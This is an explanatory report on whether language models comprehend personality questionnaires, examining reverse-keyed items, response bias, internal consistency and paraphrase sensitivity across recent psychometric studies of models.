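# Do Language Models Understand Psychological Questionnaires? Tests for Telling Comprehension from Surface Pattern Matching

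## What psychological questionnaires measure, and what "understanding" could mean for a model

A psychological questionnaire is a set of short statements or questions that psychologists use to measure attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as extraversion, anxiety or respect for tradition. People rate how well each statement describes them, and the ratings add up to a score. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also given these questionnaires to large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word and then trained further to follow instructions. Models usually answer readily, and their answers are often consistent with one another, much as human answers are.

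Researchers disagree about what that coherence means. A model might answer coherently because it grasps what extraversion is. Or it might tend to pick high numbers, give similar replies to similar sentences, or have seen the questionnaire and its scoring key during training. Whether the model is itself extraverted in any sense is a separate question, though the literature often conflates the two. A novelist can fill in a personality form as a shy character would without being shy. Because people can understand a trait without having it, a test of whether a model understands a trait does not automatically test whether the model has it.

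### Four items about extraversion

Psychologists call the attribute behind a questionnaire a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and their article is still the usual starting point for arguments about what a test measures. The individual statements are items. One short form from the International Personality Item Pool, or IPIP, a free public collection, measures extraversion with four of them:

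- "Talk to a lot of different people at parties."
- "Am the life of the party."
- "Don't talk a lot."
- "Keep in the background."

Psychologists call the two party items forward-keyed because agreeing with them indicates more extraversion. "Don't talk a lot" and "Keep in the background" are reverse-keyed because agreeing with them indicates less. Respondents choose one of five answers, from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". Under IPIP's scoring rules, these count 1 to 5 on a forward-keyed item and 5 to 1 on a reverse-keyed one, and the score is the sum. A sociable person who answers 5 and 4 on the party items and 2 and 1 on the other two scores 5 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 18 out of 20.

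A respondent who picks 4 every time, with two items reverse-scored, gets 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12, the midpoint of the scale. Any constant answer *c* gives the same total, since 2*c* + 2(6 − *c*) = 12. Human averages on the Big Five, the five broad traits that many personality questionnaires cover, also sit near the midpoint. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a reference sample whose trait averages run from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale of 1 to 5. So a "human-like" average score from a model is very weak evidence of anything.

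Internal consistency is more demanding. It is the degree to which the items of one scale vary together across respondents, and the usual summary is Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

For a scale with $k$ items, the formula compares the summed variances of the single items, $\sigma_i^2$, with the variance of people's total scores, $\sigma_X^2$, after any reverse-keyed answers have been flipped. When people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1. *Items in the Mini-IPIP*, a scoring key, gives an alpha of .77 for these four items. If the items vary about equally, this corresponds to an average correlation of roughly .46 between pairs of items. *The mini-IPIP scales* (2006), which introduced a 20-item form with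 four items per trait, reports alphas at or well above .60 in five studies.

Keying strongly affects alpha. Suppose some respondents answer 2 to every item on a four-item, five-point scale, and the others always answer 4. If all four items are forward-keyed, alpha is 1. If two are reverse-keyed, everyone's scored total is 12, so the total has no variance and alpha is undefined.

With more items, psychologists look for factors, a few underlying dimensions that would account for the correlations among all the answers. In the simplest version the answer to item $i$ is

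$$X_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the respondent's level on the dimension, $\tau_i$ a baseline for the item and $\varepsilon_i$ noise. The factor loading $\lambda_i$ expresses how strongly the item reflects the dimension. "Keep in the background" should have a negative loading on extraversion before reversal. For a Big Five questionnaire the theory calls for five factors, with the extraversion items correlating more with one another than with, say, the neuroticism items.

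### From a score to a construct

None of these statistics shows that the four items measure extraversion rather than, say, a liking for parties. That is a question of validity, which concerns what a score means. Cronbach and Meehl explained their approach with an invented test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. A psychologist can use the test to predict sweating without interpreting it. But if the psychologist claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, someone could reply that it measures academic ambition, and that ambitious students sweat over exams. The test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Those near-zero correlations provide much of the evidence against the ambition explanation,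 because we would expect sizeable ones if the test measured ambition.

They called the set of such predicted relations a nomological network. It consists of the laws that tie a construct to other constructs and to observable behaviour, and they held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in this network. They cautioned that internal consistency supports an interpretation only if the theory calls for items that go together, and that it may even lower validity. For example, four rewordings of "Don't talk a lot" would have a high alpha but would measure little beyond talkativeness. Current testing standards, as summarised in *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), recognise five sources of evidence: the content of the items, how respondents arrive at their answers, the internal structure of those answers, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of using the scores.

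### Comprehension and disposition

Two recent studies use similar statistics, but one interprets coherent answers as personality and the other as knowledge about personality. *MindShift* (2025) applied the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long clinical questionnaire, to language models. Most alphas were around 0.8, close to the human figures, and large models' scores moved in the expected direction in 95 to 100% of cases under prompts meant to bias them. The study concludes that the inventory is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) tests whether measures of one construct agree (convergent validity), whether measures of different constructs remain distinct (discriminant validity), and whether scores predict what they should (predictive validity). It treats good results as a sign of "psychological reasoning".

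At least four claims are in play. For the extraversion items they look like this:

- The model recognises what an item measures. Given "Keep in the background", it can tell that the item concerns extraversion and that agreement points to the low end.
- The model uses the construct coherently across items and tasks. The same idea of extraversion guides how it rates an unfamiliar item, how it writes a shy character and how it judges a stranger from an account of their weekend.
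- The model knows how the construct relates to others, such as which traits tend to accompany extraversion and which are largely independent of it.
- The model has the disposition itself. Across situations, and without instructions to do so, it behaves as an extravert would.

Recognition, coherent use and knowledge of relations are all part of comprehension, but disposition is not. Evidence of disposition has to come largely from how the model behaves outside the questionnaire. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) similarly distinguish abilities from dispositions in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, and point out that one cannot tell from a change in a questionnaire score which of the two has changed.

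The shifts in *MindShift* are decent evidence that large models can connect a prompt with the right answers, which is a first step toward comprehension. They are weak evidence that the models have personalities of their own, and arguably evidence against it, because a trait that changes on request nearly every time is hardly stable. For comparison, IPIP reports that people's scores on the four extraversion items correlate .75 with their scores a year later. A model may also show one kind of comprehension without another, for example by defining a construct correctly but failing to apply it.

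### Surface explanations

A model can give coherent answers without comprehension, most simply through response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item. Models often agree with both an item and its reverse. *Large language model psychometrics*, a review by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), describes work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which models favoured the option labelled "A" in political surveys. Once the researchers corrected for this, the answers looked uniformly random. If response bias drives the answers, agreement with "Keep in the background" should rise with agreement with "Am the life of the party", but it should fall if the respondent understands the construct.

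Word similarity is a subtler possible explanation. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025) describes research that used language models to predict people's answers to personality items and to analyse how the items group into factors, so much of this structure may already be in the wording. Counting shared words is too crude to explain the example, however. "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" and "Don't talk a lot" share several words but point in opposite directions. "Am the life of the party" and "Keep in the background" belong to the same scale but share almost no words. A measure of similarity that accounts for negation and context is much harder to distinguish from comprehension.

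Models may have memorised the popular questionnaires, because these are public. IPIP posts its items and scoring keys on an open website, and Lin gives the Big Five Inventory as an example of a questionnaire whose items may appear word for word in training text. A model that only recalls a questionnaire should do worse on paraphrases and worse still on newly written items, whereas a model that understands it should still do well on both.

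Models may also favour socially desirable answers. Developers train models on human judgements of their replies, which can reward agreeable ones. Ye and colleagues report that Salecha and colleagues found models shift their answers towards favourable traits, with more extraversion and less neuroticism. Items from different constructs can share this desirability. "Get chores done right away" measures conscientiousness and "Sympathize with others' feelings" measures agreeableness, but both are flattering, so a model that answers only by desirability should raise and lower its ratings of them together.

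A model may also copy correlations from published research without understanding why the traits correlate. This explanation is probably the hardest to separate from comprehension, since psychology students learn such facts from books too. The difference should show on pairs of constructs that no one has studied together, because a model would have no published correlation to copy but could still form some expectation of how they correlate if it understood both.

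In all these contrasts, as in the palm-sweating example, a result favours comprehension only if a surface explanation predicts something different. Response bias also predicts a high alpha on four forward-keyed items, so a high alpha on those items is not evidence for comprehension over response bias.

Schulz and Scheuber applied this reasoning to a related claim. In 2025 Ben-Zion and colleagues had reported that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scored as highly anxious on a clinical questionnaire after reading stories of trauma, and less so when a relaxation text followed. Schulz and Scheuber asked models from three other developers to predict what a person would score after each text. The predictions matched both changes in direction and size. The published effects are therefore what one would expect from a model familiar with writing about trauma, and they don't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxious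 state or was continuing the text plausibly. None of the 43 studies that Schulz and Scheuber audited had ruled out the second explanation.

If a model extrapolates its questionnaire answers from text, the answers don't support a claim about the model's own state, but the model may still understand anxiety. It could predict how a frightened person will answer twenty items by matching stored passages or by using a general idea of what fear does to people.

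### Who is the respondent?

Alpha, factor loadings and correlations all require respondents who differ from one another. With language models it is not obvious who the respondents are.

A researcher can treat each model as an individual and give the questionnaire to many of them. Differences in the answers are then real differences among models, so this is the natural design for testing whether some models are more extraverted than others in something like the sense psychologists use for people. However, Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, many of them built on very few pre-trained models, so the effective number of independent respondents is far smaller. Items may also correlate across models for reasons unrelated to personality, such as differences in the amount of training or in the strength of a bias toward answering yes. A pattern across models also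 does not establish what any one of them comprehends.

Another option is to sample a single model repeatedly. Models normally pick each word partly at random, so one prompt can yield several answers. Lin objects to analysing 1,000 such replies as 1,000 participants, because they share the same parameters and training history, and the confidence intervals come out too narrow. Repeated sampling is even less suited to measuring internal consistency. If each item goes into a fresh conversation with an otherwise fixed prompt, the random draws are independent, and the expected correlation between items is zero however well the model understands them. If the items share a conversation, the model may simply match its answers to the earlier ones. Repeated sampling does show how stable an answer is and, if the wording or option order is varied, how much the answer depends on the format.

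The third design is persona prompting, in which the researcher asks one model to answer as many different described people. This supplies plenty of variation for a factor analysis, but the variation comes from the descriptions. If some descriptions say that the model is outgoing and talkative, its answers to the four extraversion items should correlate across personas. Persona prompting can show whether the model can infer the right answers from a description, which is direct evidence about comprehension. The evidence is stronger if the description gives a job and a life story and never mentions the trait. The design cannot reveal the model's own disposition. Ye and colleagues say that it measures a model's "steerability". They also cite work by Han and colleagues, who found partly distinct internal components behind the values a model expresses by default and those it expresses on instruction.

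### Same construct, same process?

Cronbach and Meehl defined constructs as attributes of people. Ye and colleagues use the term "construct equivalence" for whether a construct means the same thing for a model as for people. They compare this to a known problem in cross-cultural psychology, where researchers take a questionnaire from one culture and use it in another without checking that the concept exists there in the same form. Sühr and colleagues compare the problem to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

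The statistical check is measurement invariance. In the notation above, with $g$ for the group a respondent belongs to, it requires

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

so that respondents with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of answers, whether they are humans or models. A weaker version requires only equal factor loadings. Human factors often fail to appear in model answers, and in that case comparing a model's score with a human norm makes little sense. Such a failure still has several readings, though. The questionnaire may be flawed, or the construct may work differently in models, or models may have nothing of the kind. Nor does the failure show that a model misunderstands the items. A model that describes *itself* strangely might know exactly what the items mean when they concern somebody else.

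Response-process evidence concerns how an answer is produced. Ye and colleagues call the fit between the internal process behind a response and the construct being measured procedural validity. Lin gives an example of poor fit from research on theory of mind, the ability to track what others know and believe. LLaMA2-70B outscored both humans and GPT-4 on a difficult test about social blunders. Strachan and colleagues traced this success to a rigid bias towards saying that the characters did not know something, which happened to be the right answer. When they rewrote the stories to imply that a character did know, the model failed to adjust.

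Lin's general term for this problem is mechanistic substitution, in which statistical prediction of text replaces the process that the interpretation of a score assumes. How serious the problem is depends on what is being claimed about the model. For a model to be anxious, something like an appraisal of threat has to produce its answers, and there is little reason to think that predicting text supplies one. A model could comprehend anxiety without feeling it, as a calm psychiatrist does, but the process that produces its answers would have to draw on what anxiety means. We can't tell whether a model has such a process just from knowing that it learned by predicting the next word.

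### Two views of understanding

Some of the disagreement is philosophical, and more data may not resolve it. On a functional view, using a concept reliably and correctly is understanding it, while others hold that the right internal process must produce the behaviour. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports a framework by Chen, Grimm, Russakovsky and Lombrozo that describes both positions. On ability-based accounts, a machine understands if it behaves satisfactorily and succeeds on benchmarks. On model-based accounts, a machine that does both can still lack understanding if its internal representations are inadequate. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes functional from human-like understanding and recommends describing which tasks a system performs reliably, without inferring beliefs or desires from fluent prose.

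The classic argument for examining a system's internal workings is Blockhead, which the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Blockhead has a gigantic table that lists a suitable reply to each input. It could answer every extraversion item in its table, along with every paraphrase, and most people would still deny that it understands extraversion. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding as grasping connections, and they look for internal structure that links the different manifestations of one thing. For extraversion, that would mean something like a single representation that "Am the life of the party" and "Keep in the background" shift in opposite directions. They argue that models contain such structures alongside memorised fragments and shallow shortcuts. If they are right, it is better to ask which mechanism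 handles a given task than whether the model as a whole understands.

Keller and Eisenmann add that cognitive abilities come in degrees, which affects how to interpret failures. In 2023 Ullman showed that GPT-3.5 could pass a standard story about a mislabelled bag of popcorn but failed when the bag was transparent, and concluded that such models probably have no theory of mind. Pi and colleagues later found that many of the errors on Ullman's modified stories disappeared when implications were stated explicitly, such as that a person can see into a transparent bag. Someone with a functional view can call this a fairly specific gap in reliability, while a defender of the process view will want to know how the model passed the original story.

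The two camps can agree on most of the experiments. A functionalist cares about reversed wordings and new items because a shallow strategy tends to fail on them, which makes the use unreliable. For someone who demands the right process, the same results are indirect evidence about the mechanism, and even flawless answers would not settle whether the model understands.

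## Do models answer reversed items consistently?

Reversed items are the easiest way to separate comprehension from response bias, because each leads to a different pattern of answers to an item and its reverse. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) built this contrast into a formal model of how respondents answer and applied it to 56 language models and large samples of people.

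### Separating the trait from the bias

The model treats an answer as a sum of trait, bias and noise. For respondent $i$ and item $j$,

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale of 1 to 5), $\theta_i$ is the respondent's level on the trait, and $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias $b_i$ is positive for a respondent who tends to choose high ratings regardless of the item's content, and negative for one who tends to choose low ratings.

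Averaging over many items removes most of the noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$. Write $F$ for a respondent's mean raw answer to the forward-keyed items and $R$ for the mean raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones. Then, approximately,

$$F = \theta + b, \qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

The trait pushes the two means apart and the bias moves them together, so half the difference isolates the trait and half the sum isolates the bias:

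$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F - R), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(F + R) - m$$

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items of a long extraversion questionnaire and 4.0 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 and its bias estimate is 4.1 − 3 = 1.1. It scores near the midpoint on extraversion, and its tendency to agree raises its average answer by more than a full point. If another model averages 4.2 and 1.9, its trait estimate is 4.15 and its bias estimate is only 0.05. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would have given both models a score of 4.2.

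The same logic works across a group of respondents. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of $F$ and $R$ is $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$. Both means have variance $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$ once the noise has averaged out, so their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}$$

and rearranging gives the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias:

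$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

A correlation of $\rho = -1$ means that respondents differ only in the trait, and $\rho = +1$ means that they differ only in bias. Any remaining noise pulls $\rho$ toward zero.

The model is deliberately simple and has no term, for example, for a habit of choosing the middle of the scale. A respondent who answers 3 to every item therefore gets a trait estimate of 3 and a bias estimate of 0, the same as a moderately sociable respondent who read every item carefully.

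### From three models to fifty-six

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ran an earlier, simpler version of this test in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had filled it in online. Their measure, agree bias, is the average score on the forward-keyed items minus the average on the reverse-keyed items after reverse-scoring. On a five-point scale this is $F - (6 - R) = F + R - 6$, or twice $b$ in the notation above. People averaged close to zero. GPT-4 had an agree bias of 0.6 and the other two models 1.5, which correspond to $b$ of 0.3 and 0.75. GPT-4's agree bias was higher than that of 89% of people, which is high but not unusual for a human. The figures for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 would be very rare in a person (p < 0.005).

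With three models there is no useful correlation to compute across models. Meyer and colleagues had 46 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and ten proprietary ones, among them versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok from spring 2026. Each model answered the 300 items of a long Big Five questionnaire, 60 per trait, with every item in a fresh conversation and no random sampling. Between 40 and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. The human comparison sample had 20,993 people. These are the correlations between forward and reverse means:

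| Trait | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

People who agreed more with the forward-keyed items agreed less with the reverse-keyed ones, whereas models that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with the other. By the formula above, bias accounts for 81 to 90% of the variation between models and 9 to 16% of that between people. Five models returned the same number for all 300 items. Leaving them out weakens the correlations but doesn't change their signs.

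In the ten proprietary models, the strongest in the panel, the correlations are still positive but weaker, though ten models are too few for a firm estimate. Their typical bias matches the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness and is roughly double it on openness and extraversion. Among the open models, bias varied little with model size. The correlation between the magnitude of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits and was never significant. The 81 to 90% figure therefore describes a panel of mostly small and medium-sized open models and should not be taken as the bias of, for example, a current Claude model.

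### Why consistency falls as items are reversed

Meyer and colleagues then looked at 29 instruments: the five Big Five scales and 24 measures of risk-taking, which 1,507 people had also completed. Some of the 24 are questionnaires and others are tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. Tasks can be keyed in both directions too, if the riskier lottery is option A in some problems and option B in others. A respondent who prefers risk will then switch between A and B, while one who prefers the letter B will keep choosing it.

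The response model predicts what should happen to internal consistency. After reverse-scoring, two items with the same keying have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, and two items with opposite keying have $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$. On a long scale where a proportion $p$ of the items is reversed, the average covariance between items is therefore about

$$\sigma_\theta^2 + (1 - 2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2$$

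Bias raises consistency exactly as much as a real trait does when no items are reversed, but it adds nothing when half are. So if models' answers mostly reflect bias, their consistency should fall steeply as $p$, the share of reversed items, rises.

It does. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reversed items correlates −0.95 with the average correlation between items in models, against −0.41 in people. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' average inter-item correlation is 0.61 and Cronbach's alpha runs from 0.85 to 0.96, well above what people produce on the same instruments. On balanced instruments the average correlation is close to zero, and alpha reaches −0.52 on one task. (Negative values are possible because a balanced scale has slightly more pairs with opposite keying than with the same keying.)

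This undercuts much of the earlier evidence. Ye and colleagues report that studies of closed-choice personality tests often find alphas above 0.8 in models, but low agreement between parallel versions of the same test. Those high alphas should carry almost no weight as evidence of comprehension when the questionnaire has few reversed items.

Negation does not explain the personality results, though it could make reversed items harder to read. Many of these items contain a negation, as "Don't talk a lot" does, and models have a poor record with negation. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. This is a failure of logic and need not involve any confusion about albatrosses. But when Meyer and colleagues kept only the reversed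 items without negation, the forward-reverse correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08.

They also varied the format. In some conditions they let the model see the preceding items, used the probability the model assigned to each option instead of its written answer, or presented the scale in reverse order. Across ten conditions, the correlation between reversed items and consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95, with almost no difference between smaller and larger models. They tested the proprietary models only in the standard format, so these checks do not cover them.

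### Do models lean toward yes or toward no?

Some of the 56 models lean toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, which does not fit the idea that training to please users makes models agree with everything. The 2023 results do fit it, since all three models leaned toward agreement. Meyer and colleagues also found that a model's bias is stable within a questionnaire but less so between questionnaires and tasks, and they leave its cause open.

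Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, concluded instead that models lean toward "no". In survey research, acquiescence means agreeing regardless of content, and in people the effect is about 10%. Braun asked five models to classify legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral prompt offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void". Other prompts asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, moving from the neutral prompt to the plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203%. With the "disagree" wording, four of the five models again gave more "no" answers than "void"-type answers to the neutral prompt. Braun interpreted this as a preference for the word itself.

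The comparison for the "disagree" wording uses the wrong baseline, though. "No, I don't disagree" means that the clause is valid, so the right baseline is the number of "valid"-type answers, which was much larger. A cleaner check combines the "agree" and "disagree" questions, as with forward and reverse items. A respondent who treats them as opposites must answer "yes" exactly half the time across the two. In Braun's English counts, GPT-4o answers "yes" 49% of the time and the other four models 60 to 65%. In Polish all five models are above half, at 53 to 81%, and in German some are above half and some below. Most of the models therefore lean toward "yes", at least in English and Polish. Contradictions on individual texts can cancel out in the totals, so GPT-4o's 49% doesn't establish that it was consistent. The drop in "yes" answers relative to the neutral prompt is still a real effect of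 format, but it isn't good evidence of a general bias toward "no".

A "yes" is hard to interpret partly because the word usually comes first in the list of options and also endorses whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the effects of the word, its position and the endorsement in 1.35 million trials on twenty moral dilemmas, with ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The trials crossed "approve" and "oppose" wordings with the order of the options, and a further set replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

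Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning switched off, had the largest raw bias, at −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1. Most of this (−0.70) was a bias toward the word "no", and the rest (−0.21) was a bias toward the option printed last. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear preference for rejecting things. GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly unbiased on yes/no questions (−0.08), but with neutral labels it had a bias of +0.42 toward the affirmative verdict. Yes/no questions cannot separate a bias toward the word from a bias toward the verdict. The two may offset each other, so a model can look consistent on reversed questions and still have a sizeable bias.

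All 23 model configurations that Huang tested had at least one such component clearly different from zero, and newer models were not reliably better. Whether a model leans toward yes or no seems to depend on the model and on how the question is printed.

### Paraphrase, prompt wording and option order

Reversing an item changes its meaning, so a respondent who understands it should change their answer. Paraphrasing the item or reordering its options doesn't change the meaning, so the answer should stay the same. Researchers need both kinds of test because a model that always picks 4 passes a paraphrase test perfectly but fails a reversal test.

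The early results were poor. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) found that three equivalent ways of posing the same questions gave the same model significantly different personality scores. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) drew its finding about option labels from 43 models' answers to a US census survey. Because the corrected answers were close to random, the models appeared to "represent" whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers.

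More recent models are more consistent, but the problem remains. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on World Values Survey questions in more than 167,000 simulated interviews, varying the wording and answer options in ten ways. Every model favoured the last option on the list. Larger models were generally more robust, though all remained sensitive to paraphrase. The two Gemini models in Huang's yes/no trials instead favoured the first option. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), models answered as members of demographic groups. Flipping the answer scale, which doesn't change the question, moved their average response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to about 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale.

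Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test of paraphrase on personality items in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They gave 25 open models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on darker traits such as narcissism, in 250 different item orders and with 100 paraphrases of each item. They switched off random sampling for the main tests, so any variation in the answers came from these changes. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had a typical standard deviation above 0.3 points on the five-point scale when only the item order changed. Items rewritten to suit a language model, such as "Focuses on negative aspects" in place of "Is depressed, blue", were no more stable than the originals.

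Paraphrasing added variation on top of reordering only in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters. These larger models are unlikely to understand paraphrases less well than the smaller ones. A hundred rewordings of one sentence are unlikely to all mean exactly the same thing, and the larger models may react to small differences in meaning that the smaller models miss. They may also have seen the original wording in training and treat it differently. The standard deviation alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

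*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that people interpreted reworded items consistently, while models were more sensitive to the wording. In that study, Llama 3.1 8B once answered "C" to an item that offered only A and B, which looks more like a problem with the format than an answer about personality. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that tests of sexism, racism and moral views were moderately reliable when items or prompts changed.

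Wording can also have a large effect on models' answers to questions outside personality research, even when the models have all the relevant facts. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a voting problem. The models chose option B in 4.3% of responses to one description and 68.8% of responses to the other. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions from law, medicine, finance and robotics, found that open models with moderate average accuracy could have almost no consistency across framings and phrasings of the same question. These results are weaker evidence of misunderstanding than a failed reversal, because framing also sways people who understand the question.

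It is less clear whether reasoning before answering helps. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the non-reasoning models it tested were still swayed by whether a choice was worded as lives saved or lives lost, even when they could look up more details. It also cites Ge and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models were largely insensitive to such wording. Huang's results are mixed. Reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's raw yes/no bias by 0.70. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it removed the bias toward a position on the page but not the bias toward a word. On personality items, Tosato and colleagues found that reasoning usually increased variability, because models produced different justifications and reached different answers on different runs.

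These results may be compatible. A model can work out that 200 saved out of 600 is the same as 400 lost, but it has no similar way to work out whether it is the life of the party. For that question, more reasoning mostly gives it more ways to reach an answer.

### Can a model understand the items and still fail?

*Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* describes three steps in answering an item: understanding the question, finding the answer, and placing that answer on the scale. Only the first step tests comprehension as this report uses the term, so a model can understand an item and still fail the reversal test at the second or third step.

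Huang's study has the best evidence that inconsistent answers can come from the response scale. The same models that contradicted themselves on yes/no questions gave fairly coherent numerical ratings of the same dilemmas. On an axis from −1 to +1, the ratings differed by 0.10 to 0.21 across scales and wordings, while the yes/no biases reached 0.9. Huang also had the models state a decision in their own words, with no options to choose from, and used a separate model to record each decision. The models chose a course of action in about 97.5% of replies, and the median correlation between these decisions and the ratings was 0.87. So the models had a reasonably stable judgement, and the yes/no format distorted it. Numerical ratings may not solve the problem for personality questionnaires, however, since those already use them and Meyer and colleagues still found plenty of bias.

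The middle step is a more likely source of the problem for personality items, because a model may have no answer to find. Huang found that bias was largest on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided and nearly vanished where its preference was strong. Similarly, a model that understands "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" but has no basis for rating itself could choose a number for reasons unrelated to the item's content. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, tested nine recent models and recorded unanswered items. Even after five attempts, the models gave no valid answer to 13% of all items and about 25% of the extraversion items in a Big Five questionnaire. Some of these were formatting errors, but others were refusals or statements that the item did not apply to an AI. The open models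 in Meyer and colleagues' panel could not decline to answer, because software restricted their output to the numbers on the scale.

There is also a statistical objection to reading misunderstanding into the positive correlations. The bias share $\pi_b$ compares bias with differences in trait *between models*. Developers train their models toward much the same helpful and even-tempered manner, so those differences may be small. Suppose that all models have an agreeableness of about 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and biases that average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then

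$$\pi_b = \frac{0.3^2}{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.9$$

which corresponds to a forward-reverse correlation of +0.8, about what the 56 models show. But a typical model in this example averages 4.2 on forward-keyed items and 1.8 on reverse-keyed ones. It has the direction of the items right, and so does nearly every other model.

There is decent evidence that models share a profile of this kind. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. They also found that scores moved toward socially desirable traits after alignment training, the stage that makes models behave as helpful assistants. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports consistently low neuroticism across the systems it tested. Shao and colleagues likewise found a common pattern of high prosocial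 and low dominance scores, though their nine models still differed on 19 of 20 dimensions. Shao's team could often identify a model from its answers alone, but this doesn't show that the models differ in their traits, since a stable response bias would also make a model recognisable.

However, the trait estimates in Meyer and colleagues' study cluster near 3 on all five traits. If a shared profile were the whole explanation, they would cluster well above 3 on agreeableness and well below 3 on neuroticism. Most of these models did not answer reversed items in clearly opposite directions, so the objection fails for the panel as a whole. It may still hold for larger models. Tosato and colleagues found that scores become more desirable with model size, eventually leaving the usual human range, and about half of the open models in the panel of 56 have 7.5 billion parameters or fewer.

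The pair of estimates for each model is more useful for judging comprehension than the correlation across models. If the trait estimate is far from the midpoint and the bias is small, the model's answers follow the direction of the items. If the trait estimate is near the midpoint and the bias is large, they don't, but the estimates can't show which of the three steps went wrong.

### How much does a pass show?

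If a model answers 4.2 and 1.9, we can rule out a plain preference for one end of the scale. But the model could still have learned from a published scoring key which items are reversed, or it could be choosing the flattering answer each time. For example, a model that answers 5 to every item describing a considerate person and 1 to every item describing a cold one gets a perfect result, with an agreeableness of 5 and a bias of 0. Meyer and colleagues' decomposition also counts socially desirable answering as trait. A model that picks flattering answers has to tell praise from criticism in each item, but it doesn't need to distinguish agreeableness from being a good person.

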